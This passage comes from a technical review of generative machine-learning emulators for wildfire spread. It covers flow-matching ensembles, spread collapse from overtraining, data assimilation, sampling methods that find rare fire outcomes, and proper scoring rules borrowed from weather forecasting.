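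The network takes its weather inputs from the North American Mesoscale model, a national weather forecast with a 5 km grid, rather than from the finer weather that WRF-SFIRE computes around the fire. A forecaster can therefore run the network without first running an atmospheric model, but the inputs leave out the wind that the fire generates. They also describe the weather only at the middle of the three-hour period, so they can miss a wind shift that starts and ends within it.

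### How flow matching draws an outcome

Let $Y$ be an arrival-time map from a simulation, scaled so that −1 is the start of the three hours and 1 is the end. Let $\epsilon$ be a map of random draws from a standard normal distribution. Flow matching joins the two with a straight line:

$$Y_t=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,Y,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Here $t$ measures progress from noise to outcome, not elapsed time in the fire. Along the line, each cell's value changes at a constant velocity, $Y-\epsilon$. If a cell's noise is 0.8 and the fire reaches it after 54 minutes, which is −0.4 on this scale, the velocity is −1.2. A quarter of the way along, the value is 0.5.

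Training draws an example, a noise map and a value of $t$ at random. The network $v$ receives the mixture $Y_t$, the inputs $X$ and $t$, and has to predict the velocity. The loss is the squared error:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,v(Y_t,X,t)-(Y-\epsilon)\,\big\|^2.$$

Squared error again makes the network learn an average, here the average velocity of all the lines that pass through the same point for the same inputs. Averaging velocities does not blur the outcome, because at every point the average velocity moves the same net amount of probability as the separate lines do. Noise that follows it therefore ends up with the distribution of real outcomes. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the averaged velocity field is too complicated to compute directly, but training on one example at a time gives the same gradients as training on that field.

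To draw an arrival-time map, the computer starts from fresh noise and solves

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=v(y,X,t)$$

from $t=0$ to $t=1$ in small steps. Each starting noise map leads to one fire, and a different noise map leads to another. Diffusion sampling also turns noise into an outcome in steps, and Lipman and colleagues treat diffusion as a special case of flow matching with a different path.

An invented example with one house shows how the path settles on an outcome. Suppose the house is equally likely to burn at once (−1) or escape for the full three hours (1). At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise and contains no information about the outcome, so the velocity points at the average, 0. Suppose the value is 0.3 halfway along. If the outcome is 1, the noise must have been −0.4 and the velocity is 1.4. If the outcome is −1, the noise must have been 1.6 and the velocity is −2.6. Noise of −0.4 is 3.3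 times as likely as noise of 1.6, so the weighted average velocity is about 0.47, which pushes the value up towards 1. Draws that start above zero end at 1 and those that start below zero end at −1, so half go each way. A network trained with squared error to predict the arrival time directly would return 0, which means the fire arrives after 90 minutes, although neither possible outcome has it arriving then.

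### Why a simulator without chance gives a spread

WRF-SFIRE is deterministic, so the emulator's samples are meant to vary only because of factors missing from the emulator's inputs, such as fuel moisture and the wind the fire generates.

Each training input, a map of the burned area with its wind, terrain and fuel, appears only once and has a single outcome. The model therefore has to learn the range of possible outcomes by comparing different fires. A network with enough capacity could instead learn to return the outcome it saw for each input, the same one every time.

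Dasgupta, Fardisi and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional flow matching for physics-constrained inverse problems with finite training data*, work out what happens when training goes on too long. Several of them also worked on the fire model. In one of their two cases, the network interpolates smoothly between training inputs, and for a new input $x$ it learns the velocity

$$v(y,x,t)=\frac{\bar y(x)-y}{1-t},$$

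where $\bar y(x)$ is a weighted average of the training outcomes with similar inputs. Every draw then ends exactly at $\bar y(x)$, whatever noise it started from. In the other case, the network treats groups of similar inputs alike, and its draws are copies of outcomes from the training set.

Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated the first problem with a network trained on five examples, where the correct standard deviation was about 0.25. After 1,000 rounds of training, the samples still resembled the starting noise. After 3,000 rounds, when the loss on separate test data was lowest, they were close to the correct distribution. After 15,000 rounds their spread was much too small, and after 50,000 it was even smaller. More data delays the problem, and the researchers recommend stopping when the test loss stops falling.

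Shaddy and colleagues followed that advice and kept the version of the network with the lowest test loss, so the width of their ensembles depends on when training stopped as well as on what the inputs leave out. They calculated the test loss on the same 12 reserved fires that supplied all the published scores. Choosing among versions of one network probably improved those scores only a little, but it would have been cleaner to choose the version using a third group of fires, kept out of both training and testing.

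### Carrying 200 fires through a day

A 24-hour forecast takes eight three-hour steps. In the first step, the network draws 200 arrival-time maps from the starting burned map. The program then turns each one into a burned map, adds the weather for the next three hours and draws one new outcome from it. Member 57 at hour 12 continues member 57 at hour 9, so the ensemble stays at 200 individual fires. Kang and Kim's network instead uses averaged inputs, which describe fires that could not exist.

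The emulator passes only the burned map from one step to the next, which probably makes the ensemble too narrow over a day. In WRF-SFIRE, a fire in unusually dry fuel generally stays in dry fuel. In the emulator, a member that grew fast in one step, as if its fuel were dry, can grow slowly in the next because its inputs don't record the dryness. If moisture changed every step's growth by the same percentage, drawing its effect independently at each of eight steps would produce only about 35% ($1/\sqrt8$) of the spread in total growth that a lasting difference would. The researchers did not test for this, but they could by comparing the ensemble's spread after 24 hours with the variation among simulations that start from similar burned maps.

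The model is also limited by the size of its square, which covers 1,024 ha. Some of the simulated fires burned several times that area in three hours. Shaddy and colleagues suggest dividing a large fire into squares and forecasting each one, but they note that the forecasts for neighbouring squares would have to share information to avoid breaks in the fire front. Sampling each square separately would also lose the joint distribution at the edges, so a road that crossed two squares could burn in one and be clear in the other for no physical reason.

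### How close the forecasts came to the simulator

The researchers began with an idealised fire, a burned circle 150 m across on flat, uniform ground, and changed one input at a time. Average growth over 200 draws rose with wind, temperature and slope and fell with humidity, as it should. Growth was lowest at a wind speed slightly different from zero. This small asymmetry is an error in the network, which should treat all compass directions alike because the training examples were randomly rotated.

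Most of the 1,200 three-hour test cases had Dice scores (equivalent to F1) between 0.8 and 0.9. The researchers then made two 24-hour forecasts for each of the 12 test fires, one from ignition and one from the perimeter 12 hours later.

| Average over 12 fires | From ignition | From the 12-hour perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of burned cells that the forecast caught | 0.85 | 0.96 |
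| Share of forecast cells that did not burn | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Correlation of spread with error | 0.46 | 0.45 |

These are good scores for a day-long forecast built from eight steps. The detection and false-alarm rates imply that the forecast fire was about 9% too small when started from ignition and about 12% too large when started from the perimeter. The Dice score compares total burned areas. If these include the ground that burned in the first 12 hours, the forecast gets credit for area it was given, which partly explains the better score from the perimeter. If a fire doubled in size during the forecast, a map with no growth would score 0.67. The paper does not report how such a map would score on these fires.

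The model took just over a minute on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor to generate 200 fires for one three-hour step, and about nine minutes to generate 200 fires for 24 hours. An agency could rerun the 24-hour ensemble whenever new weather data arrived. The paper gives no running time for WRF-SFIRE on the same fires, so the size of the speed-up is unknown.

Shaddy and colleagues computed the first three scores in the table (Dice, detection and false alarm) from only one fire per ensemble, the medoid, which is the member with the smallest average distance to all the others. If 120 members burned north and 80 burned south, the medoid would be a northern fire, and removing the southern fires would not change the scores. An ensemble of 200 copies of the medoid would get the same three scores as the real one.

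Only the correlation uses the spread. It measures whether the medoid is wrong in the cells where the members disagree about the arrival time. Even a perfect ensemble would not reach 1, because the size of an error depends partly on chance. If errors were normally distributed with exactly the stated spread, the correlation could not exceed about 0.80. A value of 0.46 therefore shows that the spread gives some indication of where the forecast may be wrong. But halving every spread would leave the correlation unchanged, so it cannot detect the overconfidence that Dasgupta and colleagues warn about. A calibration test would have detected it, but the paper reports none.

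Shaddy and colleagues did not train a network with squared error on the same simulations, so their results cannot show whether flow matching did better. They also compared the forecasts only with WRF-SFIRE, so the Dice score of 0.87 does not measure how closely the simulator matched the 12 real fires.

On real fires, flow matching has so far done worse than ordinary networks in at least one comparison. Gopakumar and Pannozzo (2026), in *WildfireSpreadBench*, trained six models to predict where satellites would detect fire the next day in the United States, on a 375 m grid. A standard U-Net beat the flow-matching model on all five scores, with an F1 of 0.57 to 0.59 compared with 0.40 to 0.43. The flow-matching model also predicted only 80% as much fire as the satellites detected.

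This result is weak evidence about flow-matching ensembles, because Gopakumar and Pannozzo scored a single draw, which does badly on cell-by-cell scores even when the model is perfect. Averaging 50 draws would have been a fairer comparison with networks that output a probability map. But the researchers could see the test scores while developing the flow model, which should have improved its results.

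### Forecasting only the size of the fire

A planner deciding how many crews to request may need the burned area rather than a map. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Wildfire Size Using Conditional Flow Matching* (Lee, Shaddy and Oberai, 2026) uses the same 140 training fires and 12 test fires to forecast size alone. Such a model can give the chance that a fire will pass 1,000 ha, which a burn-probability map can't, but it can't predict where the fire will spread.

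The network takes 24 numbers as input: the current burned area, the area three hours earlier, two wind components, humidity, temperature, four measures of terrain, and the amounts of 14 fuel categories. The weather, terrain and fuel values summarise a 7.5 km square around the ignition point. The network predicts the growth after one, two and three hours. Because the inputs include the earlier area, a member that has been growing fast can keep doing so, which partly makes up for the spatial model's lack of memory.

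Growth varies enormously between fires. The median growth in three hours is 148 acres (60 ha), the mean is 384 acres (155 ha) and the largest is 13,100 acres (5,300 ha). Lee and colleagues therefore train on the logarithm of growth plus one, divided by its largest value:

$$\hat Y=\frac{\ln(Y+1)}{\ln(Y^{\max}+1)}.$$

Taking the logarithm of fire growth keeps the few huge values from dominating the training. It does not strictly rule out negative growth, contrary to the paper's claim, because the network can still draw a value below zero. Such a value converts back to a loss of less than one acre. The logarithm also makes small errors large for big fires. With a maximum of 13,100 acres, an error of 0.05 on the transformed scale multiplies or divides growth by about 1.6.

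For each of the 1,200 three-hour cases, the researchers drew 1,000 outcomes and used their mean as the forecast. The symmetric percentage error, which divides the gap between forecast and simulation by the average of the two, was 0.39, equivalent to forecasting about 1,480 acres for a fire that burns 1,000. The forecasts explained 56% of the variation in growth. For 24-hour forecasts of the 12 fires, with 100 ensemble members each, the error in final size was again 0.39. The ensemble closely followed one sudden run of thousands of acres, but some fires in light wind and low temperatures grew more than any member had predicted.

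In this paper's one direct check of the spread, the simulated growth was within one standard deviation of the ensemble mean in 54% of cases. A well-calibrated normal distribution would give 68%. The figure is usually higher for distributions with a long tail of large values, which fire growth has, and is 86% for the exponential distribution. The ensembles are therefore too narrow, off-centre or both. If the errors were normal and centred, the true spread would be about a third larger than the stated one.

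Training for too long could be part of the cause. Lee and colleagues used the network after 10,000 rounds, which they describe as just past the lowest test loss, and say this keeps the spread from collapsing. But Dasgupta and colleagues' analysis implies that the spread shrinks as training continues past that point. Computing the 54% figure for several versions of the network from earlier in training would show whether this mattered, and would take little extra work.

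### Correcting the forecast with new observations

Even the best simulators drift away from a real fire within a day or two, so a forecaster has to correct them as new observations come in. This is called data assimilation, and it needs to know how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose the ensemble puts the fire front 5 km from a town's reservoir, with a standard deviation of 2 km, and an aircraft then measures 7 km, with an error of 1 km. If both errors are normal, the best estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

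$$\frac{5/2^2+7/1^2}{1/2^2+1/1^2}=6.6\text{ km}.$$

A single forecast has no variance to put into this formula, and an overconfident ensemble has a variance that is too small. If the ensemble's standard deviation were 0.5 km, the estimate would be 5.4 km, because the formula would give little weight to a good measurement.

The ensemble Kalman filter, a standard method in weather forecasting, applies this rule to every number that describes the state. It also uses how those numbers vary together across ensemble members. If the members that spread furthest north also spread furthest east, an observation of the northern edge corrects the eastern edge too. This relationship can be calculated from an ensemble of whole fires, but not from a burn-probability map.

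The filter works less well when the possible states form separate groups, because it moves all members by the same linear rule. Dasgupta and colleagues tested flow matching on a small problem of this kind, using a simplified three-variable model of the atmosphere. A noisy measurement of one variable left two separate groups of possible states. After training on 1,000 pairs of states and measurements, the flow model drew samples from both groups, and its results closely matched a reference calculation that used 100,000 samples.

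The emulator of Shaddy and colleagues suits this kind of correction because the only fire information it uses is the current burned map. After an update, each member can restart from its corrected map. In their tests, though, all 200 members started from one exactly known map. Satellite detections are coarser, with each 375 m wide pixel covering 225 of the emulator's cells. In *Generative Algorithms for Wildfire Progression Reconstruction from Multi-Modal Satellite Active Fire Measurements*, Mallia, Kochanski and colleagues (2025) trained a generative adversarial network on WRF-SFIRE simulations to estimate a fire's early growth from satellite detections and terrain height. The network draws many possible histories, and each one could provide the starting map for a different member. Shaddy and colleagues list joining the two kinds of model as future work.

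*Fire-EnSF* (Shi, Wang and Liu, 2025) uses a diffusion-based method to correct forecasts of real fires. The fires are simulated with FARSITE, and each ensemble member is a fire perimeter stored as a list of corner points. The method repeats four steps every half day.

1. Run FARSITE forward from each member's perimeter, and shift the points at random, because FARSITE with embers switched off has no chance of its own.
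2. Place new points along every perimeter so that all the forecasts and the observed perimeter have the same number, in the same clockwise order.
3. Start each member from noise and remove the noise in steps. At each step, one term pulls the points towards that member's forecast, and another pulls them towards the observed perimeter. The pull of the observation grows as the noise falls.
4. Use the corrected perimeters as the starting points for the next half day.

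No neural network needs training, because a formula gives both pulls. The drawback is that the pull towards the forecast depends only on the member's own forecast, with a strength that the researchers set by tuning. It ignores how much the members' forecasts differ, so, unlike in the reservoir example, the forecast does not get less weight when the ensemble is wide.

Shi and colleagues compared their method with the ensemble Kalman filter on a simulated system of 2,500 variables that each doubled at every step, not on a fire. With 100 ensemble members, the new method had a much lower error and took 0.67 seconds, compared with 3.63 for the filter. However, the researchers had tuned their method against the true values.

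The researchers then tested the method on four Californian fires, with about 30 ensemble members and satellite perimeters every half day. FARSITE alone strayed far from the observed perimeters, and the Kalman filter produced tangled outlines that FARSITE could barely process. The new method stayed close to the observations and finished within an hour, while the Kalman filter needed at least two days. But the researchers measured its accuracy against the same perimeters they had used for the correction, so a method that copied the satellite outline would have had no error. A fair test would forecast the next half day from the corrected members and compare the result with the next perimeter before using that perimeter for correction.

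The test also left out fires that had split into separate areas, so it does not cover fires that spread by spotting. The method corrects the fire's position but not the cause of the forecast error. Shi and colleagues kept fuel moisture fixed throughout, with the finest dead fuel at 6%. If a fire outruns the forecast all morning because its fuel is at 3%, the noon correction moves the perimeter outwards, but FARSITE then underestimates the afternoon's spread in the same way. Giving each ensemble member its own fuel moisture would let the observed growth correct that value too, since the members with drier fuel would match the satellite observations. The emulator of Shaddy and colleagues has no moisture input, so it could not use the corrected moisture in the next forecast.

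## Finding outcomes that are unlikely but dangerous

A generative model that has learned the right probabilities produces a rare fire only as often as such a fire would happen. Suppose a fire has a 1 in 255 chance of crossing a river and reaching the town on the far side. An ensemble of 200 simulated fires, the size that Shaddy and colleagues use, has a 46% chance of including no such fire. A map made from that ensemble would then show no risk to the town, even though the model's probabilities were correct.

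### How long ordinary sampling takes

Gerard and Sullivan built MMFire, a set of simulated fires, to study this problem. For each case, they picked a random place in the western United States and downloaded its real fuel and terrain data. A simulator based on Rothermel's equation spread a small fire for ten minutes, then continued it for ten more under each of eight steady winds from directions 45° apart. Each case therefore has eight possible futures, or modes. MMFire has 9,608 starting states on grids of 64 by 64 cells, including 2,108 for testing.

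The futures have probabilities of 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6%, 3.1%, 6.3%, 12.5%, 25.1% and 50.2%, from rarest to most common. The diffusion model trains on them at these frequencies and is not given the wind direction.

If an outcome has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For the rarest future, $p=1/255$.

| Fires drawn | Chance that the rarest future is missing |
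|---|---|
| 16 | 94% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 200 | 46% |
| 763 | 5% |

The rarest future takes 255 draws to appear, on average. Seeing all eight takes a little longer, because sometimes a more common one comes last:

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\sum_i\frac{1}{p_i}-\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{p_i+p_j}+\sum_{i<j<k}\frac{1}{p_i+p_j+p_k}-\dots$$

This comes to 305 draws. Gerard and Sullivan give about 307.

Drawing 763 fires for a 95% chance of seeing a rare outcome is practical for a single fire with a fast model. One such model drew 32 fires for each of 2,108 test cases in 88 minutes, or about 13 fires a second, so 763 draws would take about a minute. The emulator of Shaddy and colleagues would need about 34 minutes to simulate 763 fires over 24 hours. An outcome with a chance of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 draws for the same 95% chance of appearing, which would take that emulator most of a day.

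### Three ways to avoid drawing the same fire again

Gerard and Sullivan tested three ways to change how a trained diffusion model samples fires without retraining it. All three act at the start of denoising. A burn map has little fine detail, so the model determines nearly everything about it, including the fire's direction, while the map is still mostly noise.

Their own method is clustering, which draws many rough fires and finishes only a few.

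1. Start from 256 noise maps and run one denoising step on each, which gives 256 rough predictions of the final fire.
2. Sort the predictions into eight groups of similar shape.
3. Keep the most central prediction in each group and discard the other 248.
4. Finish denoising the eight that remain.

The fires come from the unmodified model, so the method cannot distort them, but it loses most of the rare futures. In 256 draws, a perfect model would produce about 7.5 of the eight futures on average, but the eight fires that clustering kept covered only 3.8. Gerard and Sullivan attribute this to the futures' uneven probabilities and the model's errors. A future with a 0.4% chance appears about once in 256 draws, and the algorithm cannot distinguish that single fire from a badly drawn one.

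The rough predictions may also be part of the problem. In theory, a diffusion model's first prediction, made from pure noise, should be close to the burn-probability map in every draw. The groups would then be based on small differences between these predictions, although Gerard and Sullivan report that the first prediction is often fairly close to the final fire.

Particle guidance makes the fires in a batch repel one another. Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, developed it for images and for the shapes of molecules, where users want a few varied examples. The network first predicts a clean map $\tilde x_i$ for every fire in the batch. The program then scores the similarity of each pair:

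$$k_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\tilde x_i-\tilde x_j\rVert^2}{h}\right).$$

The similarity is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones, and $h$ sets how quickly it falls. The program then works out which small change to each noisy map would most reduce its total similarity to the others, and adds a multiple of that change to the denoising step. Gerard and Sullivan did this only at the first step, because doing it at every step gave almost the same result on their street-scene data.

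The direction of the push is not based on how fires behave, so a strong push can produce maps of fires that could not happen. On the street scenes, the strongest setting lowered the quality score from 0.956 to 0.695.

SPELL, short for sparse repellency, leaves most fires alone. Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, draw a shield of radius $r$ around each predicted map and correct another map only if it falls inside:

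$$\Delta_i=\sum_{b\neq i}\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r}{\lVert\tilde x_i-\tilde x_b\rVert}-1\right)(\tilde x_i-\tilde x_b).$$

For yes-or-no maps, the distance between two maps is the square root of the number of cells in which they differ. The radius for MMFire is 9.5, which corresponds to 91 differing cells, or about 2% of the map. If two predicted fires differ in 49 cells, their distance is 7, and SPELL adds 36% of their difference to each prediction. If they differ in 100 cells, their distance is 10, which is outside the radius, so SPELL leaves them unchanged.

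Gerard and Sullivan set the radius from the training data by averaging the smallest distance between two different futures of the same starting state. They applied SPELL only in the first two of ten denoising steps so that the remaining steps could correct any errors it introduced.

### What the coverage score shows

Gerard and Sullivan compare the methods using a score called HM IoU*. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two fires share divided by the total area they cover. HM stands for Hungarian matching, a procedure that pairs each true future with a different generated fire to maximize the total overlap. The score is the average IoU over the pairs. The asterisk means that identical futures count once, as when a lake stops the fire under two different winds. Gerard and Sullivan also count how many distinct futures appear among the generated fires by assigning each fire to the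 true future it most resembles.

| Method | Futures shown by 8 fires | HM IoU*, 8 fires | Minutes | Futures shown by 32 fires | HM IoU*, 32 fires | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 3.4 | 0.638 | 26 | 4.7 | 0.751 | 88 |
| Clustering | 3.8 | 0.662 | 110 | 5.0 | 0.770 | 175 |
| Particle guidance | 4.0 | 0.694 | 29 | 5.5 | 0.796 | 156 |
| SPELL | 4.4 | 0.713 | 25 | 6.0 | 0.830 | 137 |

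The times cover all 2,108 test cases and are approximate because the computers were shared. For 32 fires, the SPELL row shows the version that also pushes each new batch of eight away from earlier batches.

Errors in the model explain little of the low coverage of independent draws. Eight draws from a perfect model would also show an average of 3.4 of the eight futures.

SPELL roughly halves the number of fires needed. With 16 fires, it scores 0.784 in 55 minutes, better than 32 independent draws do in 88 minutes. But its 32 fires still miss two of the eight futures on average. The published results don't show which ones, so we can't tell how often SPELL finds the 0.4% future, which would be more useful than the average for finding dangerous outliers.

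A method also scores on HM IoU* for futures it did not find, because every future includes the ground that had already burned. If independent draws perfectly reproduced the 3.4 futures they find, those would contribute 0.425 to the score. The actual score is 0.638, so the other 4.6 futures must overlap by an average of at least 0.37 with leftover draws that show a different outcome.

The score also ignores how often the model draws each future. A model that drew all eight futures equally often would show 5.3 of them on average in eight independent draws, more than SPELL does, although its probabilities would be badly wrong. To avoid rewarding this when choosing which trained model to use, Gerard and Sullivan drew 64 fires per case and picked the model whose mix of futures was closest to the true one.

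The benefit also depends on how uneven the probabilities are. On lung scans that four experts had outlined, with each outline equally likely, SPELL scored 0.535 with four samples, compared with 0.523 for independent draws. The probabilistic U-Net, an older generative model, did better than both at 0.573, although it was the weakest method on the fires.

### Listing the futures without sampling

*Deterministic Mode Proposals* (Gerard and Sullivan, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, drops random sampling. Its network takes a starting state and returns 16 burn maps in one pass, always the same 16 for the same input. Each map is meant to show a different possible future. A second, smaller network gives each map a selection score between 0 and 1, so that users can discard duplicates and bad maps.

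When all eight futures are available in training, each step works as follows.

1. The network produces its 16 proposals.
2. Hungarian matching pairs each true future with a different proposal.
3. Training moves the paired proposals towards their futures and leaves the other eight alone.
4. The selection scores move towards 1 for paired proposals and 0 for the rest.

The researchers also trained a version on one future at a time, drawn with the uneven probabilities. Each training step changes only the proposal closest to that future. Each proposal therefore learns the average of the futures closest to it instead of the average of all eight, and if there are enough proposals, each can match a single future. A rare future gets few training steps, but the common ones do not pull its proposal away.

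Selection scores are harder to train this way, because a proposal that does not match the future shown in training may match another possible future. The loss accounts for this with the assumption that half of the proposals are valid. The network then keeps an average of 14 of its 16 proposals, including near-duplicates, while the version trained on all the futures keeps 7.9.

| Method | Fires per case | HM IoU* | Minutes |
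|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic U-Net | 16 | 0.637 | 12 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 32 | 0.687 | 27 |
| Diffusion with SPELL | 16 | 0.784 | 55 |
| Diffusion with SPELL | 32 | 0.830 | 137 |
| Proposals, trained on one future at a time | 16 | 0.909 | 2 |
| Proposals, trained on all futures at once | 16 | 0.923 | 2 |

The proposal network covers the possible futures much better than the generative models, in a small fraction of the time. Part of its lead comes from the choice of score, because the network's training pairs proposals with futures and rewards close matches, which is nearly how HM IoU* works. A diffusion model also learns to reproduce the probabilities of the futures.

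MMFire also suits the method unusually well. Every case has the same eight wind directions, and the same one is always the rarest, so one proposal can specialise in fires driven by the north wind, another in those driven by the north-east wind, and so on. Real fires, which may or may not jump a motorway, have no such fixed list of outcomes. Gerard and Sullivan acknowledge that the approach fails when the possible outcomes form a continuous range instead of a few distinct kinds. Proposing too many futures does little harm, though, since coverage with 32 proposals for eight futures was as good as with 16 or slightly better.

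### Getting probabilities back

A list of proposals has no probabilities attached, but Gerard and Sullivan recover them from a flow-matching model trained on the same data. At the very start of the flow, the velocity points from the noise $y_0$ to the average of all the futures. If the proposals are $\hat y_k$ and their unknown probabilities are $w_k$, then

$$v(y_0,0\mid x)=\sum_k w_k\,(\hat y_k-y_0).$$

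The program evaluates the velocity for 64 noise maps and finds the best-fitting nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

Adding $y_0$ to both sides gives $\sum_k w_k\hat y_k$, which is the burn-probability map, so the method looks for the mix of listed fires that reproduces that map. In principle, a deterministic network that outputs accurate burn probabilities could supply the map just as well as a flow model.

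The method cannot recover more information than the map contains. In the two-road example, the map shows a burn probability of 0.6 in the north and 0.4 in the south. If the list contains only a northern fire and a southern fire, their weights must be 0.6 and 0.4. If it also contains a fire that burns both sides and one that burns neither, a second solution fits equally well, with 0.2 for the north alone, 0.4 for both and 0.4 for neither. The method had this problem with the street scenes, where four kinds of object switch on and off independently. It did well there only after the researchers built that independence into the calculation.

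The researchers evaluated the recovered probabilities with a Brier skill score, using a baseline that gives every future equal probability. On MMFire, proposals trained on all futures scored 0.94. Proposals trained on one future at a time scored 0.20, or 0.82 after they removed near-duplicates.

These scores barely measure how well a forecast estimates the probabilities of rare futures. A forecast that assigned zero probability to the four rarest futures and added their combined 6% to the most common one would still score about 0.98. A score of 0.82 corresponds to a typical error of about 7 percentage points per future, which is too large to distinguish 0.4% from 4%.

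### Do the probabilities matter?

Gerard and Sullivan argue that, for safety, planners mainly need to know what could happen so that crews can prepare, and that "knowing the exact probabilities is less important". In *Storylines*, the climate scientists Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) similarly recommend describing physically consistent sequences of events without assigning them probabilities. They say that people respond better to a concrete event than to a statistic, and that planners can start from a weak point and work backwards to the events that would expose it.

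Shepherd and colleagues give the example of New York, where researchers had simulated the flooding that particular storms would cause. Before Hurricane Sandy, the transport authority removed signal equipment from subway tunnels that were likely to flood. Most of the subway reopened within about a week, and Shepherd and colleagues suggest it might otherwise have taken a month.

A list of dangerous simulated fires without probabilities is most useful for choosing precautions that take little effort. If one simulated fire cuts the south road, a commander can send someone to check that the forest track is passable, whether the chance of that fire is 0.4% or 4%. The decision to evacuate a town depends on the probability, because evacuation is worth its cost only if the chance of the loss is greater than the cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If evacuation costs 1 million dollars and would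 prevent 50 million in losses, the threshold is 2%. A fire with a 3.1% chance would justify evacuation and one with a 0.4% chance would not, but the list would not distinguish them.

The exact probability rarely matters, but its rough size often does. The climate argument also rests partly on how hard climate probabilities are to check, because the observational record is short and the models share errors. But fires happen every year, so forecasters can compare their probabilities with what burned.

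Repelling the samples from one another makes probabilities harder to estimate. If SPELL worked perfectly and the eight simulated fires covered all eight futures, each future would make up 12.5% of the ensemble. The rarest would then appear 32 times as often as it should, and a house that burned only in that future would appear to have a 12.5% chance of burning instead of 0.4%. Corso and colleagues write that the ready-made version of particle guidance does not preserve each sample's own distribution, and Kirchhof and colleagues show that SPELL spreads samples evenly over the possible outcomes.

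In *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance*, Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya (2026) looked for a way to push samples apart without shifting their probabilities. They found a push that preserves each sample's probabilities as long as the samples are independent, but proved that it adds no diversity in that case. The push does add diversity when the samples start from noise maps that depend on one another, but it can then shift the probabilities.

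A small ensemble cannot both sample futures with the right probabilities and reliably include a rare one. If the rarest future has probability 1/255 and each of eight sampled fires has the right probabilities, the expected number showing that future is 8/255, or 0.0314. The chance that at least one shows it cannot exceed 3.14%, however the draws depend on one another, and independent draws already reach 3.09%. Any method that finds the rarest future much more often in eight fires must therefore draw it too often.

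The way out is to draw it too often and then correct for that. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Regularized Joint Sampling with Importance Weights for Flow Matching*, give each sample the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)},$$

where $p$ is the probability density under the original model and $p'$ is the density when the samples repel one another. A fire that appears 32 times too often counts for 1/32. They train a small extra network to estimate the weights, since nobody can calculate $p'$ directly.

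The test used a two-dimensional distribution with ten clusters, each half as likely as the one before, and measured how far the estimated cluster probabilities were from the true ones. Samples that repelled one another had an error of 0.088 without weights and 0.071 with them. Using the same computing time to draw more independent samples gave an error of 0.077. The weights corrected the estimates, but the gain over independent sampling was small even in this simple setting, and a fire map has thousands of cells.

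### Choosing a method for a real fire

Independent draws are the safest basis for estimating a probability, if the model is fast enough to produce many of them. With 1,000 draws, the estimate for an outcome with a 0.4% chance has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. That error is half the probability itself, but small enough to show that the chance is well below 2%.

SPELL and the proposal network are better for listing a few fires for planners to consider. Someone should check each fire on the list before acting on it. Every method scored 0.999 for image quality on MMFire, but that score only penalises a proposed fire for burning cells that burn in none of the eight futures, so a fire that spread north and south at once, which no wind could produce, could still score well. Running the simulator with the wind that would produce the proposed fire is a better check.

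A forecaster can also combine the proposal network with independent sampling. The network lists possible fires, and the forecaster then draws 1,000 independent samples and counts how many most resemble each listed fire. If none of the samples resembles a listed fire, that fire probably has less than a 0.3% chance of happening, or the proposal is a mistake.

These methods aren't necessary for MMFire. Only the wind is hidden from the model, so an analyst with the simulator could run all eight directions and take their probabilities from a weather forecast. Sampling is more useful when nobody can list the causes in advance, as with embers landing across a river. MMFire doesn't simulate embers, and its fires last twenty minutes in a steady wind with no firefighting. Its rare futures are the ones the researchers assigned low probabilities, regardless of what lies in the fire's path. Gerard and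 Sullivan have not yet tried any of the methods on observed fires, and one obstacle is that a real fire shows only one of its possible futures.

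## Training on one observed outcome per case, as weather forecasting does

Each day's weather, like each real fire, happens only once. Learned weather models train on a single observed outcome for each starting state, yet they now beat the best physics-based ensembles on most scores.

### How single outcomes can teach a distribution

Training does not need the full range of outcomes for any one case, because it only has to get an average right. Let $S(F,y)$ be the penalty for forecasting the distribution $F$ when $y$ happens. Over $n$ past cases with inputs $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the network minimises

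$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}S\big(F(x_i),y_i\big)\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[S(F(X),Y)\mid X\big]\Big].$$

Each $y_i$ is one draw from the true distribution for its input. A penalty is a proper score if a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities. With such a penalty, the inner average is lowest when $F(X)$ is the true conditional distribution. A second outcome for the same input would make the average less noisy, but the true distribution would still give the lowest expected penalty.

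Two recent weather models are trained by drawing two forecasts for each past case. The loss is zero if the observed value lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the observed value to the nearer forecast. This is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for two forecasts, corrected for the small ensemble. Suppose that after a certain kind of morning the afternoon wind is either 10 or 30 km/h, equally often.

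| The network draws | Loss on a 10 km/h day | Loss on a 30 km/h day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 or 30, equally often | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 or 40, equally often | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A network that always draws 10 km/h scores best on a day when the outcome is 10 km/h, but over many days it scores worse than a network with the right spread. Drawing only 0 or 40 does not improve the score. The two draws often fall on either side of the outcome, but half the time they both fall on the same side.

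A diffusion or flow-matching loss also works with one outcome per input, as in the fire emulators of Yu et al. and Shaddy et al.

A network can learn the range of outcomes from one outcome per case only if similar cases recur. If it can memorise its cases, it will return each observed outcome with no spread, which is the failure that Dasgupta and colleagues described. To learn that something happens 10% of the time, give or take 2.5 points, a network needs the equivalent of about 144 comparable cases. Weather records contain many similar cases. A global grid with points every 0.25° has about a million points, so heat that occurs in one reading out of 10,000 at a given place is present at about a hundred points at any moment, bunched into a few heatwaves. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so training on a heatwave in Spain helps it forecast one in Texas.

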